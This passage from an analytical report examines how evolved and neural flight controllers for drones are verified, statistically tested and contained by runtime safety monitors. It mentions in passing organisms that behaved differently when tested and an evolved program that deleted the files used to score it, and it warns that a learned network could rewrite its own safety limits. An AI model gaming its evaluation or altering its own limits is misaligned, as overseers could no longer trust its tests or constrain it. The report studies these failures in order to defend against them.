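| 0.4 to 0.6 | First | $r=3.4-6x$ | −0.2 |
| 0.6 to 1 | Both | $r=6x-3.8$ | −0.2 |

The fourth combination, with only the second neuron active, can't occur. The solver finds that the drone turns towards the border in a strip about 67 metres wide, around 0.6 kilometres out. Tests every 250 metres would miss this strip. If an engineer changes the 6 in the definition of $r$ to a 4, the lowest output becomes 0.2 and the limit holds everywhere.

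With $n$ neurons there can be up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Solvers avoid checking most of them by showing that whole groups are impossible or harmless, but no known method is fast on every network.

Guy Katz of Stanford University and colleagues tested such a method on networks of that size in *Reluplex* (2017). The networks came from an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises drones when to turn. The system's advice filled a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons between its inputs and outputs, and learned from examples rather than evolving. One property the team checked was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The method proved this and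 several other properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on some.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of situations it must cover as well as the size of the network. If a proof about the two-neuron drone covers only positions within 300 metres of the border, neither neuron is active and there is just one case to check. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools, has included an image-recognition network with more than 100 million connection strengths, but the tools had to check only small changes to particular pictures. A safety limit on an aircraft has to hold across a wide range of speeds, positions and headings, so a far smaller network can be harder to verify. Even so, size alone would probably not rule out proofs about the tiny evolved networks that Cao and colleagues flew.

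### Correct turns that ended in a collision

Most of these proofs cover a single decision. *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance* (Cook, Arnett and Cohen, 2017) shows how a series of correct decisions can still end badly. Its fuzzy system steers small drones away from each other. People appear to have designed the system's rules without evolution.

The researchers proved that two drones that can sense each other choose compatible manoeuvres, and that the fuzzy controllers always turn in the intended direction. They then simulated 25,116 hours of flying over central Ohio with a second layer of protection switched off. The drones made 8,252 avoidance manoeuvres. Twice, a pair came within 60 metres of each other, which the researchers counted as a collision.

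In these cases, two drones were flying side by side on nearly parallel paths, and each turned away from the other. But their sensors covered only the half-circle in front, so the turn put each drone out of the other's view. The system had no memory, so each drone went back to its ordinary navigation, which turned it towards the other again. This cycle repeated until the drones were too close, even though every avoidance turn was in the correct direction.

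With the second layer switched on, there were no collisions in 9,277 hours. This is weak evidence that the layer solved the problem, because even at the earlier rate, fewer than one collision would be expected in that time.

The proof about turn directions also covers only two drones at a time. If a drone meets several others, the system calculates a turn for each and averages them. A hard left to avoid one drone and a hard right to avoid another could average out to flying straight ahead.

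A proof about the whole flight has to include the aircraft's motion, because each command changes the situation in which the controller makes its next decision. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran did this for the early ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that only flew straight. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer (2019) had earlier proved similar networks safe within set bounds on how the aircraft moved, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened those bounds.

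The proofs about the tank did not include the game's movement or damage either. Ernest and colleagues write that with a model of these they could ask whether any friendly unit could ever be lost, but that this would be much more difficult. Verdier and Mazo's proofs about evolved controllers do include motion, but for systems far simpler than an air battle.

### Exact numbers and perfect sensors

While Cook and colleagues were developing their system, the solver found a case in which two drones approached head-on and made turns that did not separate them. One drone was off the other's centre line by five thousandths of a trillionth of a degree. This happened because one rule left out a boundary it should have included, and the researchers fixed it.

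The solver could find such a tiny case because it treats numbers as exact, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds them. Near 180 degrees, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish two angles that close together. Rounding could therefore put the aircraft on the opposite side of a boundary from where the proof places it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021) found inputs for which image-recognition networks broke a verifier's guarantees. Engineers can guard against rounding by proving a limit with some margin or by modelling the computer's arithmetic, though this makes the proof harder.

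A solver may also need a simplified formula. The one that Arnett and colleagues used for the pendulum can't handle sines, so they substituted

$$\sin x\approx x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}.$$

Their pendulum never leaned more than about 7 degrees, so the error was below one part in a billion. An aircraft can turn 180 degrees, and at that angle the same formula gives about 0.52 when the true value is zero.

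Sensors are a bigger problem. The fourth tank property forbids firing when a shell would injure a friendly unit, and the game supplies every unit's exact position and health. On a real aircraft, the corresponding proof would show that the controller does not fire when its sensors report friendly forces near the target, but not that the sensors detect those forces.

Engineers can allow for a sensor's error if they know how large it can be. Suppose the distance sensor on the first invented drone can read up to 10 metres too high. The drone must then turn away at every reading below 60 metres, and the repaired rule makes it do so. But the error of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians is much harder to bound reliably.

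Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, had the same problem with a hand-written controller for a civilian drone. In their earlier model, a sensor sent the message that another aircraft was approaching. The model contained no positions, so they could show that the controller responded to the message but not that the drone stayed 500 feet from the other aircraft. They therefore built a model that included physical distances, proved the 500-foot limit for it, and checked the model against a flight simulator. A flight simulator is also a model, so comparing the two can reveal disagreements but can't rule out an error they share.

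The University of Oxford's *New Foundational Structures for Engineering Verified multi-UAVs* gives two examples from 1996 of failures that such gaps can cause, though neither vehicle used an evolved controller. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself just after take-off because of a numeric overflow, and the DarkStar drone crashed because of what the Pentagon called deficiencies in its modelling and simulation.

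### If the controller changes after the proof

A proof applies to one version of the controller, though not every change in flight invalidates it. If ALPHA's adjustments to its firing range are one more input to fixed rules, a proof that covers every value of that input still holds. But if the controller rewrites its rules or moves the boundaries between "near" and "far", someone has to prove the limit again.

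Ernest and Cohen planned for ALPHA to build and update a three-dimensional map of the area each enemy weapon could reach. A proof could treat the map as an input and cover every map that might arise, but the controller might then have to avoid actions that would be safe with the true map. The alternative is to restrict how far the map can change in flight and prove that the controller respects the limit for every map within that range.

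Repairs made on the ground raise the same issue, because an engineer who changes a rule to satisfy one property can make the controller violate another. The solver therefore has to check every property on the list again after each repair.

### How well do fuzzy trees suit verification?

The developers' claim is partly right. Fuzzy rules of the right form can be written as short formulas, and an engineer can often trace a counterexample to a readable rule. Changing "low" to "very low" in one line fixed the medical aircraft's fault. A large neural network usually has no such line to edit, so an engineer who finds a fault may have to retrain it.

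This advantage depends on the designers' choices. The pendulum controller converted neatly because its designers restricted the shape and overlap of the grades and how the rules combine. Ernest and colleagues say that fuzzy logic does not automatically make a system explainable. The number of combinations to check can also grow quickly when rule sets feed into one another. If each set has two inputs with five grades each, it has 16 regions, so a chain of ten sets could have up to $16^{10}$ combinations, or about a trillion. A solver may be able to skip most of them, but ALPHA has more than 150 inputs, while each rule set in the tank study has only two.

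Fuzzy trees do not close the other gaps either, because a readable rule does not make a sensor more accurate or a model of the air more complete. Cook and colleagues' drones used fuzzy rules, and two pairs still collided after the proof.

The published evidence supports using fuzzy trees for limits on single decisions, especially when the controller is small and the inputs are reliable. Most of this evidence comes from people who developed the method or sell the software. Outsiders could judge the claim about ALPHA much better if its makers published even one limit on its weapons, along with the proof or the counterexample.

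## How much testing would justify confidence?

No feasible number of test flights could show that an evolved controller is as safe as people expect an airliner to be. Ten thousand simulated flights without a violation would support the claim that it breaks a limit on fewer than about 3 flights in 10,000, and only in conditions like the simulated ones. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years of flying. Testing is still worthwhile because it can cover things most proofs leave out, such as a whole flight in wind with inaccurate sensors.

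### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller breaks a limit on a fraction $p$ of its flights, and each flight is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ flights without a violation is then $(1-p)^n$. Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence rule out any value of $p$ that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

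$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 flights without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a fleet would break the safety limit about six times in 20,000 missions.

The same rule applies to hours. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

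The most commonly quoted limit for catastrophic failures on airliners is one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this limit, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects against an enemy conflicts with the simple design that protects against faults. For a limit of one failure in a million hours, a hundred aircraft could finish the test in three and a half years.

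### The 1993 arguments and the replies

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

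Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could justify confidence sooner by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so a long failure-free record from before a repair is weak evidence that the repaired version is reliable.

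Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through the beliefs of the person judging the system. If that person starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running a million. Someone who concludes from that test that the system will probably last a million hours must have been almost sure of that before the test.

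The success of earlier products is also weak grounds for that conviction. If a method has produced $n$ good controllers in $n$ attempts, and the judge again started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will be good is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is about 92 per cent when $n = 10$.

Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. One of Barlow and Oh's evolutionary runs, on a cluster from the early 2000s, simulated 36 million hours of flight spread over 300,000 candidates, so three billion hours would take only about 83 such runs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that such tests are feasible, but point out that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the software that judges each result can be trusted. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an error in the simulator hides violations, three billion hours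 without a recorded violation won't remove that chance.

They also reject the fixed limits that some readers had drawn from their earlier paper, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much reliability anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

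Butler and Finelli had already allowed one exception, for systems that rarely have to act. If a system handled one input a month, and a tester could try an input every tenth of a second, the tests for their one-in-a-billion target would take 16 days. Weapon release seems to qualify, since a drone might send a firing request only a few times per mission, and three million simulated requests would support a failure rate of one in a million. But this works only if separate software handles the requests and nothing else can fire the weapon. Without that separation, a controller like ALPHA, which can reassess a fight every 6.5 milliseconds, would have more than 150 chances a second to fire wrongly.

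### Barlow and Oh's robustness tests

The most thorough published test of evolved flight controllers is probably the one Barlow and Oh ran on their radar-seeking drone. Their fifty evolutionary runs produced 25,000 controllers, too many to test properly, so they reduced the number in three steps.

1. They kept the 1,602 controllers whose average results met all four of their performance standards.
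2. They flew each of these 100 times against each of five types of radar. For each type they took the 35 per cent that failed least often, and 298 controllers were in the top group for all five.
3. They kept the 10 whose worst failure was mildest, because they preferred a consistently mediocre controller to an unpredictable one.

They then compared the 10 with two controllers designed by people. Each of the 12 flew 10,000 times against each type of radar in each of 16 conditions, for a total of 9.6 million flights.

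A "failure" in these tests meant missing any one of the four standards, not crashing. The standards, none of which was a safety limit, required the drone to take at most 20 per cent longer than the shortest possible time to get within range of the radar, fly level for about half the way, circle closely and make few sharp turns.

The table compares the best evolved controller with a conventional one, which steers by the radar's bearing and how fast that bearing changes. The radar here is the easiest type, which stays in one place and transmits all the time.

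| Condition | Evolved controller: flights failed | Conventional controller: flights failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as during evolution (bearing error 10°, 80 knots, no wind) | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| Bearing error 15° | 0.00% | 100% |
| Bearing error 20° | 0.00% | 100% |
| Bearing error 25° | 0.01% | 100% |
| Bearing error 30° | 99.65% | 100% |
| Speed 50 knots | 0.00% | 100% |
| Speed 100 knots | 0.00% | 92.92% |
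| Wind 5 knots | 0.02% | 0.39% |
| Wind 10 knots | 16.33% | 0.05% |
| Wind 20 knots | 78.96% | 97.54% |
| Wind 30 knots | 61.05% | 98.36% |

These results suggest that evolved controllers are not always more fragile than designed ones. Barlow and Oh had tuned the conventional controller to one sensor accuracy and one speed, and it failed almost completely when either changed. The evolved controller coped with both changes. However, the conventional controller did better in a 10-knot wind. Its worst failures across all the tests were also milder than those of any other controller, which matters because a safety limit can depend as much on how badly a controller fails as on how often.

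The evolved controller's results also show that a clean test record is weak evidence about untested conditions. The controller flew 30,000 times without a failure at bearing errors of 10, 15 and 20 degrees, and failed once in 10,000 flights at 25 degrees. At 30 degrees it failed on nearly every flight, which an engineer would have had no reason to expect from the tests at smaller errors.

A rare condition can dominate the overall failure rate. Suppose the bearing error is 10 degrees on 999 flights out of 1,000, and a damaged sensor raises it to 30 on the other. The overall failure rate is then

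$$0.999\times0+0.001\times0.9965\approx0.1\%,$$

which is more than three times the 0.03 per cent that 10,000 clean flights at 10 degrees would suggest.

Testers also cannot assume that the harshest condition will cause the most failures. The evolved controller failed less often in a 30-knot wind than in a 20-knot wind. Barlow and Oh attribute this to measurement uncertainty, but with 10,000 independent flights in each condition, chance should shift the figures by only about one percentage point, and the difference was 18. Either the flights were less independent than they appear or the stronger wind really did cause fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software can behave like this because, whereas a bridge usually fails when the load gets too heavy, a program fails on particular combinations of inputs, which need not be extreme.

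The other types of radar were harder. The best controller failed on 13.87 per cent of flights to a radar that moved and transmitted intermittently, even in the conditions in which it had evolved.

### Selection uses up a test

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the tests had no part in choosing the controller. Suppose that all 1,602 of Barlow and Oh's shortlisted controllers failed on 4 per cent of flights. If each flew 100 test flights, about 27 of them (1.7 per cent) would have a perfect record by luck. An engineer who picked one of these and applied the rule would claim a failure rate below 3 per cent, although the true rate is 4 per cent.

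If each of $k$ candidates flies $n$ fresh random flights, the chance that any candidate with failure rate $p$ or worse gets a perfect record is at most $k(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p\approx\frac{3+\ln k}{n}$$

when $p$ is small. Barlow and Oh picked the best of ten controllers after 10,000 flights in each condition, so a perfect record supports a rate below 0.053 per cent instead of 0.03. The correction is far larger during evolution, when 300,000 candidates fly only 30 times each. The approximation is too rough for so few flights, but the exact calculation shows that a perfect record would support only a failure rate below about 41 per cent.

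The formula also fails if every candidate faces the same test cases, because evolution can favour programs that suit only those cases. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt evolved 80 programs for the aircraft brake, scoring the candidates in each run on 25 simulated landings. Feldt then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. These programs failed an average of 13 per cent of the landings by breaking a limit on stopping distance or force, and the best of the 80 failed 392.

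The remedy is to keep some tests back, run them once on the finished controller and accept the result. If engineers use a failure to repair the controller, those tests have influenced its design, and the repaired version needs new ones. Even new tests give false confidence if the controller behaves differently when tested, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

### Searching for failures

Random testing estimates how often a controller fails when conditions vary as they did in the tests. But an enemy would deliberately look for the jamming or manoeuvre that makes an armed aircraft misbehave, and testers can look for it before an enemy does.

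Evolution is one way to do this. The candidates are situations instead of controllers, and a situation scores higher the closer it brings the aircraft to breaking a limit. In *Safety validation of sense and avoid algorithms using simulation and evolutionary search* (2014), Zou, Alexander and McDermid of the University of York applied this to software that keeps drones from colliding. Their simulation could produce an enormous number of encounters, so they used evolutionary search to steer it towards difficult ones.

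A search that rewards only danger may produce encounters that would never happen. The York group's *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution* (2016) therefore adds a second goal, so that the search favours encounters that reveal a fault and are likely in the real world. The group also studied ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose logic a computer generates from a model and a set of preferences. Because no programmer wrote that logic line by line, ACAS X is more like an evolved controller than most flight software is. Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016), in *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System*, say that generating the logic this way creates new problems for safety assurance.

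Search can find far more failures than random testing for the same effort. This matters because one detailed simulated flight can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). At three minutes each, 10,000 flights would occupy a computer for three weeks. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) saved simulation time by training a small neural network to predict how close a drone would come to two obstacles. The network screened many layouts, and the full simulator flew only the promising ones. The drone used conventional obstacle-avoidance software, not an evolved controller. Of 900 simulated flights, 375 (42 per cent) came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10 per cent for the random layouts used to train the network.

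The results are not fully comparable, since the random layouts came from a single straight route and the search covered three other missions. The network's typical error was 0.5 metres on the original route but 1.46 metres on a mission that crossed the obstacle area three times. The search also kept finding similar flights. Its obstacle layouts were the most varied of the four methods compared under the 2026 rules of a drone-testing competition, but its flight paths were among the least varied. It may therefore have missed some kinds of failure, even though it found many failures.

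*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) compares fuzzing with ordinary testing on small drones, again with conventional software. Fuzzing is a search method that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. The development team had found only one of the failures that fuzzing found, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights over 18 months.

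The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures, because the search doesn't draw its cases from ordinary use. A clean result might mean that the controller is safe or that the search was poor. Testers therefore need random tests to estimate a failure rate, and searches to find failures that random tests would miss.

### Three controllers and a vote

If one controller can't be shown to be reliable enough, a designer might use three and follow the majority. With each failing on a fraction $p$ of cases, independently of the others, the majority fails on

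$$3p^2-2p^3$$

of them. Three controllers that each fail once in 1,000 cases would together fail about three times in a million. Evolution makes the idea attractive because extra versions cost little. Feldt's 80 runs took five days and needed no human intervention.

The weak point is the assumption that programs fail independently. Feldt formed all 120 possible trios from the ten best programs, and only 41 failed less often than their own best member. The trio that improved most failed 444 times, compared with 559 for its best member, but it would have failed only about 100 times if its members had failed independently. The best single program failed 392 times, fewer than that trio. Feldt took the vote after each landing was over, and notes that voting during the landing might mask more errors.

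The programs tended to fail on the same landings because some landings were harder than others. On 22 of the 10,000 landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed. Light, fast aircraft were among the difficult cases, probably because the programs made poor use of the aircraft's mass. Some pairs of programs failed on quite different landings, but these tended to be bad programs. Among the ten best, the lowest correlation between the failures of any two was 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same landings.

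Feldt then tried to make the programs differ more from one another. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (1998) describes 435 more versions, evolved with 29 combinations of settings such as the scoring penalties and the mathematical functions available. Theory suggested that programs would fail together less often the more their settings differed. Feldt found that one of the theory's assumptions did not hold in any of the cases, so greater differences did not guarantee fewer shared failures.

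Programs written by people have the same problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and far more of them failed together than would be expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still conclude, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that using several versions brings some gain in reliability over using one.

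Designers can't easily find out how large the gain is. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. Engineers who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Evolved versions share another weakness because the same simulator and fitness function produced them all. Feldt calls this evaluation software a single point of failure. If an overflow gives perfect scores to violent braking, as it did in Feldt's earlier work, all three controllers may brake violently, and voting among them would not catch the fault.

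Designers could require all three controllers to agree before the aircraft fires. This would prevent more wrong shots than a majority vote would, but it would also block more correct ones. It wouldn't prevent a wrong shot if all three controllers chose to fire.

### What flight tests add

All the figures for Barlow and Oh's drone come from a simulator, so they can't establish with certainty how a real aircraft would behave. Barlow and Oh argue that a controller should perform well in reality if it copes with a wide range of simulated noise and the real noise falls within that range. But they cite earlier experiments in which simulated noise levels that were very different from the real ones gave no assurance of real-world performance.

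The researchers' own real-world evidence is thin. They evolved new controllers for a wheeled robot whose microphones could misjudge a sound's direction by about 45 degrees, and one of these controllers succeeded in all ten trials. By the exact version of the $3/n$ rule, ten successes show only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The arena was also small, representing only the last mile or so of a flight, and trials on a wheeled robot can't test whether a controller would stall an aircraft.

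Simulator tests can be a good guide to real flight. *FlightDiffusion* (2025), which tested a learned controller rather than an evolved one, reports flying nine manoeuvres 20 times each in a simulator and again in reality, with no statistically significant difference in overall success. But 20 flights are too few to reliably reveal a rare failure. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

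In other cases the gap has been serious. One of Cao and colleagues' evolved networks passed every simulated check when combined with a conventional controller, then crashed a real drone. The researchers who used fuzzing tried to reproduce six of their simulated failures outdoors. Four happened again, and the pilot had to take over during the tests to save the drone. The other two involved a geofence, the software boundary a drone is supposed to stay inside, which the researchers suspect the simulator modelled poorly. These errors made the simulated drone look worse than the real one. A simulator with the opposite error would hide violations of the limit that most concerns people near a border.

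*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) recommends testing in four stages. Engineers first run the software in a simulator, then connect the drone's real computer to the simulator, then fly the drone under controlled conditions, and finally fly it where it will be used. According to the guide, many commercial developers skip the early stages because of time pressure or cost.

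Real flights are too few to establish a low failure rate directly, since even 300 without a violation would only support a rate below 1 per cent. They are much more useful for checking the simulator's assumptions. Barlow and Oh's drone reads the radar's bearing once a second, so an hour in the air gives 3,600 readings to compare with the true direction. If the typical error is 12 degrees, the simulated results for 10 and 15 degrees are relevant, but if it is 30, the controller is likely to fail.

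The same measurements can set limits on the conditions in which the aircraft may be used. Tests in winds of up to 5 knots could support flights in those winds, provided that an onboard system measures the wind and keeps the controller from flying on when the wind exceeds 5 knots.

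## Can a separate safety system contain a controller that nobody fully understands?

A separate safety system can keep an aircraft within a limit, even if nobody fully understands the aircraft's controller, as long as a simple program can measure how close the aircraft is to breaking the limit and predict whether there is still time to avoid doing so. This works well for borders and minimum heights, but not for rules about which vehicles the aircraft may attack, because the safety system would have to recognise the vehicles itself.

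The makers of a safety monitor don't have to understand the controller, but they do have to show that the monitor's sensors, predictions and emergency manoeuvre are good enough, even though an enemy may be trying to make any of these fail.

### The last safe moment

Many of these systems use the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller proposes commands, a monitor checks them, and a trusted backup controller takes over when necessary. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the design dates from about 20 years earlier, and engineers certify the monitor and the backup in advance.

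On an aircraft, one version would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The evolved controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre, such as a hard turn away from the border.
4. If the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft inside the limit, the monitor passes the command on. If not, the backup takes over now, while its manoeuvre still works.

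The third step is necessary because an aircraft can be inside a limit and already certain to break it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could save it. If the brakes can slow a car by $a$ metres per second every second, the highest safe speed at a distance $d$ from the wall is

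$$v=\sqrt{2ad}.$$

With $a=8$ and $d=25$, that is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. A monitor that intervened only when the car reached the wall would be too late to prevent a crash.

The simulated manoeuvre must also end in a state that the vehicle can maintain indefinitely. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop as a car can, so its backup manoeuvre might end with the aircraft circling well inside the border.

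Hobbs and colleagues point out that making the main controller more complicated doesn't make the monitor harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the controller changes. That would suit a controller like ALPHA, whose makers wanted it to keep learning during missions. But they say a monitor should add to people's confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

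*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later design that replaces the original scheme's advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In simulations of groups of F-16 fighters, this design provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

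Other designs replace the sudden switch with a gradual one. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the proposed command $u_d$ with the backup command $u_b$:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_d+\lambda\,u_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the remaining safety margin and $\beta$ sets how sharply the backup takes over. If the margin is measured in seconds and $\beta$ is 0.5, the backup has less than 1 per cent of the control at 10 seconds, 37 per cent at 2 seconds and all of it at zero.

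### How far from the border must the drone turn?

Barlow and Oh's radar-seeking drone flies at 80 knots, or 41.2 metres per second, and can bank at up to 45 degrees. Suppose it is heading straight for a border and the backup manoeuvre is a level turn at full bank. The radius of the turn is

$$R=\frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}=\frac{41.2^2}{9.81\times1}\approx173\text{ metres},$$

where $V$ is the speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ the bank angle. If one second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of the turn, the drone covers another 41 metres. In still air, the monitor must therefore act at least 214 metres from the border.

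A tailwind adds more than one might expect. With 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) of wind behind it, the drone covers 56.6 metres during the delay. After a quarter turn its nose points along the border, but the wind is still carrying it across. It must keep turning, through about 112 degrees in all, before it stops getting closer. For a wind $w$ and a delay $t$, the distance needed is

$$D=(V+w)\,t+R\left(\sin\theta+\frac{w}{V}\,\theta\right),\qquad\cos\theta=-\frac{w}{V},$$

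where $\theta$ is the angle of the turn in radians. With the 30-knot tailwind the turn itself takes 286.7 metres, so the total is about 343.

| Tailwind (knots) | Distance needed (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 214 |
| 10 | 254 |
| 20 | 297 |
| 30 | 343 |
| 40 | 392 |

These figures do not account for the time the drone needs to roll into the bank. Each second of rolling could add as much as 41 metres in still air, or 57 metres with the 30-knot wind.

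If the monitor's designers assumed still air, a 30-knot tailwind would carry the drone about 129 metres over the border, even though the monitor had worked exactly as proved. If they allowed for 30 knots and the tailwind reached 40, the drone would cross by 49 metres. If they always allowed for 40 knots, the monitor would interrupt the controller 178 metres sooner than necessary on a calm day.

The wind can also push the drone towards the border while it circles at the end of the manoeuvre. A full circle at this speed and bank takes about 26 seconds, during which a 30-knot wind would carry the drone some 400 metres. The backup would have to fly upwind or adjust its circles, and in a wind of more than 80 knots the drone could not hold its position.

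### A hard boundary for a combat drone

In 2017, Husain and Porter proposed a monitor for a much more ambitious aircraft. Several independent controllers would suggest actions, and a neural network would weigh the suggestions and pick a sequence. The drone could add targets to its own list, and the proposal's table of actions includes engaging a weapon.

Because the network's behavior can't be guaranteed, the paper relies on a filter that holds the network's output to "not-to-violate parameters". It gives few details of the filter and doesn't name any of the parameters. Nor does it describe a backup controller, so it is unclear what the drone would do after the filter rejected a command. Limiting individual actions is also weaker than the Simplex check, which considers what could happen next.

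The drone would store its safety limits in the same database as its maps, objectives and past performance, and sensor data would update the maps during flight. Designers would need to prevent the learned network from changing the limits too. Without that protection, the network might change them, just as the evolved program deleted the answer files used to score it.

### Checking routes before the drones fly them

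*Formal Development of Policing Functions for Intelligent Systems* (Bogdiukiewicz, Butler and colleagues, 2017), by engineers at the University of Southampton and the drone company TEKEVER, fully specifies a narrower problem. It describes ground-station software that checks routes proposed for a group of drones by an unpredictable planning program or a person. This "policing function" sends the routes to the drones only if every pair of aircraft will stay a minimum distance apart.

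The team wrote the requirement as mathematics and refined it step by step into a C program, with proofs linking the steps. For each pair of straight route sections, the program finds the moment when the two aircraft would be closest.

Suppose one drone flies east at 40 metres per second and reaches a crossing point after 50 seconds. Another flies north at the same speed and reaches that point after 60. At both of those moments the drones are 400 metres apart. But halfway between them, at 55 seconds, each is 200 metres from the crossing point, so the distance between them is

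$$\sqrt{200^2+200^2}\approx283\text{ metres}.$$

If the minimum is 300, the routes conflict. A program that checked only at 50 and 60 seconds would approve them.

The function also allows for slow radio links. After the ground station sends a new route, the drone may be flying either the old route or the new one until it confirms the change. The function therefore requires both routes to be clear of all other aircraft's routes.

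In tests, it checked 400 routes of 25 waypoints each in less than 10 seconds, which involves comparing about 46 million pairs of route sections. That is fast enough for planning a flight but far too slow for air combat. The engineers could switch between a human planner and automatic ones without changing it.

The proof covers only the planned routes and does not show that a drone will stay on its route. Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues also leave communication failures, drifting clocks, uncertainty about the world and the security of the radio link to later work. In a war, the enemy would try to cause several of these problems.

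### The record on fighter aircraft

The monitor with the best operational record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is used with human pilots and entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

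Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor was still shouting over the radio when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. At least one save involved an aircraft other than the F-16. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 that was reportedly upside down when the software took control.

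The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the deaths that occur when F-16 pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. The system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow, its angle of attack is too high or a subsystem it depends on has failed. Some of these gaps are deliberate. Pilots can also switch the system off.

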